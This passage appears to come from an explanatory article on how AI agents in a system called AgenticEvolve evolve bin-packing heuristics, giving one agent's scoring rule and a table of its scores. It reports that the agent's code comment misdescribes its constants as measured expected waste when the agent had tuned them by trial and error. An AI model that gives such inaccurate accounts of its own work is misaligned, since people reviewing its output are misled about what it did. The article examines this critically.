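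One agent's experiments come close to an explanation. The agent first ran BestFit on 400 lists and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, which no item can fill. It then estimated U(r), the space that a bin with r units left will still have at the end of the list. Below 20 this is simply r, and above 20 it is mostly between 7 and 11. Finally, it wrote a rule that puts each item where it reduces expected waste the most:

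score = U(r) − U(d) − 0.005d

Here d is the leftover, as before. The idea is easy to understand and gives a reason for avoiding gaps just below 20. On the hidden lists, this program reduced the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

The actual program is less tidy than the idea. The agent adjusted the values of U by trial and error to improve the packings, and the adjusted table has some odd features. Evaluating the printed code for an item of size 50 gives these scores, which are not in the paper:

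| Leftover | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 5.20 |
| 14 | −0.32 |
| 18 | −5.84 |
| 25 | 1.88 |
| 50 | −0.25 |
| 70 | −0.60 |
| 100 (empty bin) | −0.35 |

The rule ranks an empty bin above any partly filled bin that would have 15 to 22 units left, which is the familiar avoidance of medium gaps. It also ranks an empty bin above any partly filled bin that would have more than 50 left, so an item of size 50 never goes into a partly filled bin that holds less than 50 units. The agent's explanation doesn't account for this. In the agent's last experiment, a smoothed version of the rule did slightly worse, so some of the irregularities may be useful, but the experiment didn't test this one separately.

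The comment at the top of the code is also partly wrong. According to it, the values of U come from repeatedly estimating waste and updating the rule. Peng and colleagues checked the agent's records and found that the values came from the trial-and-error adjustment. Anyone relying on the comment would mistake the table for a measurement of expected waste, when the agent had tuned it to improve the score.

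The evidence therefore shows that AgenticEvolve produces better programs, but not that it produces reliable explanations. The score depends only on the number of bins, and the researchers did not test whether the agents' accounts of their programs were correct. The program with a clear idea behind it was only the first submission in its run. The final programs from the same language model averaged 4.46% excess on the hidden lists, and the paper contains no comparable account of how they work.

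The records of the experiments could still help a researcher study a final program, since they show what the agent tried and what happened. They may even be necessary, because some programs use constants that don't appear in the code. Across all the methods and both packing and scheduling tasks, four of the 90 final programs set some of their constants each time they start, within a time limit, so the values can change with how busy the computer is.
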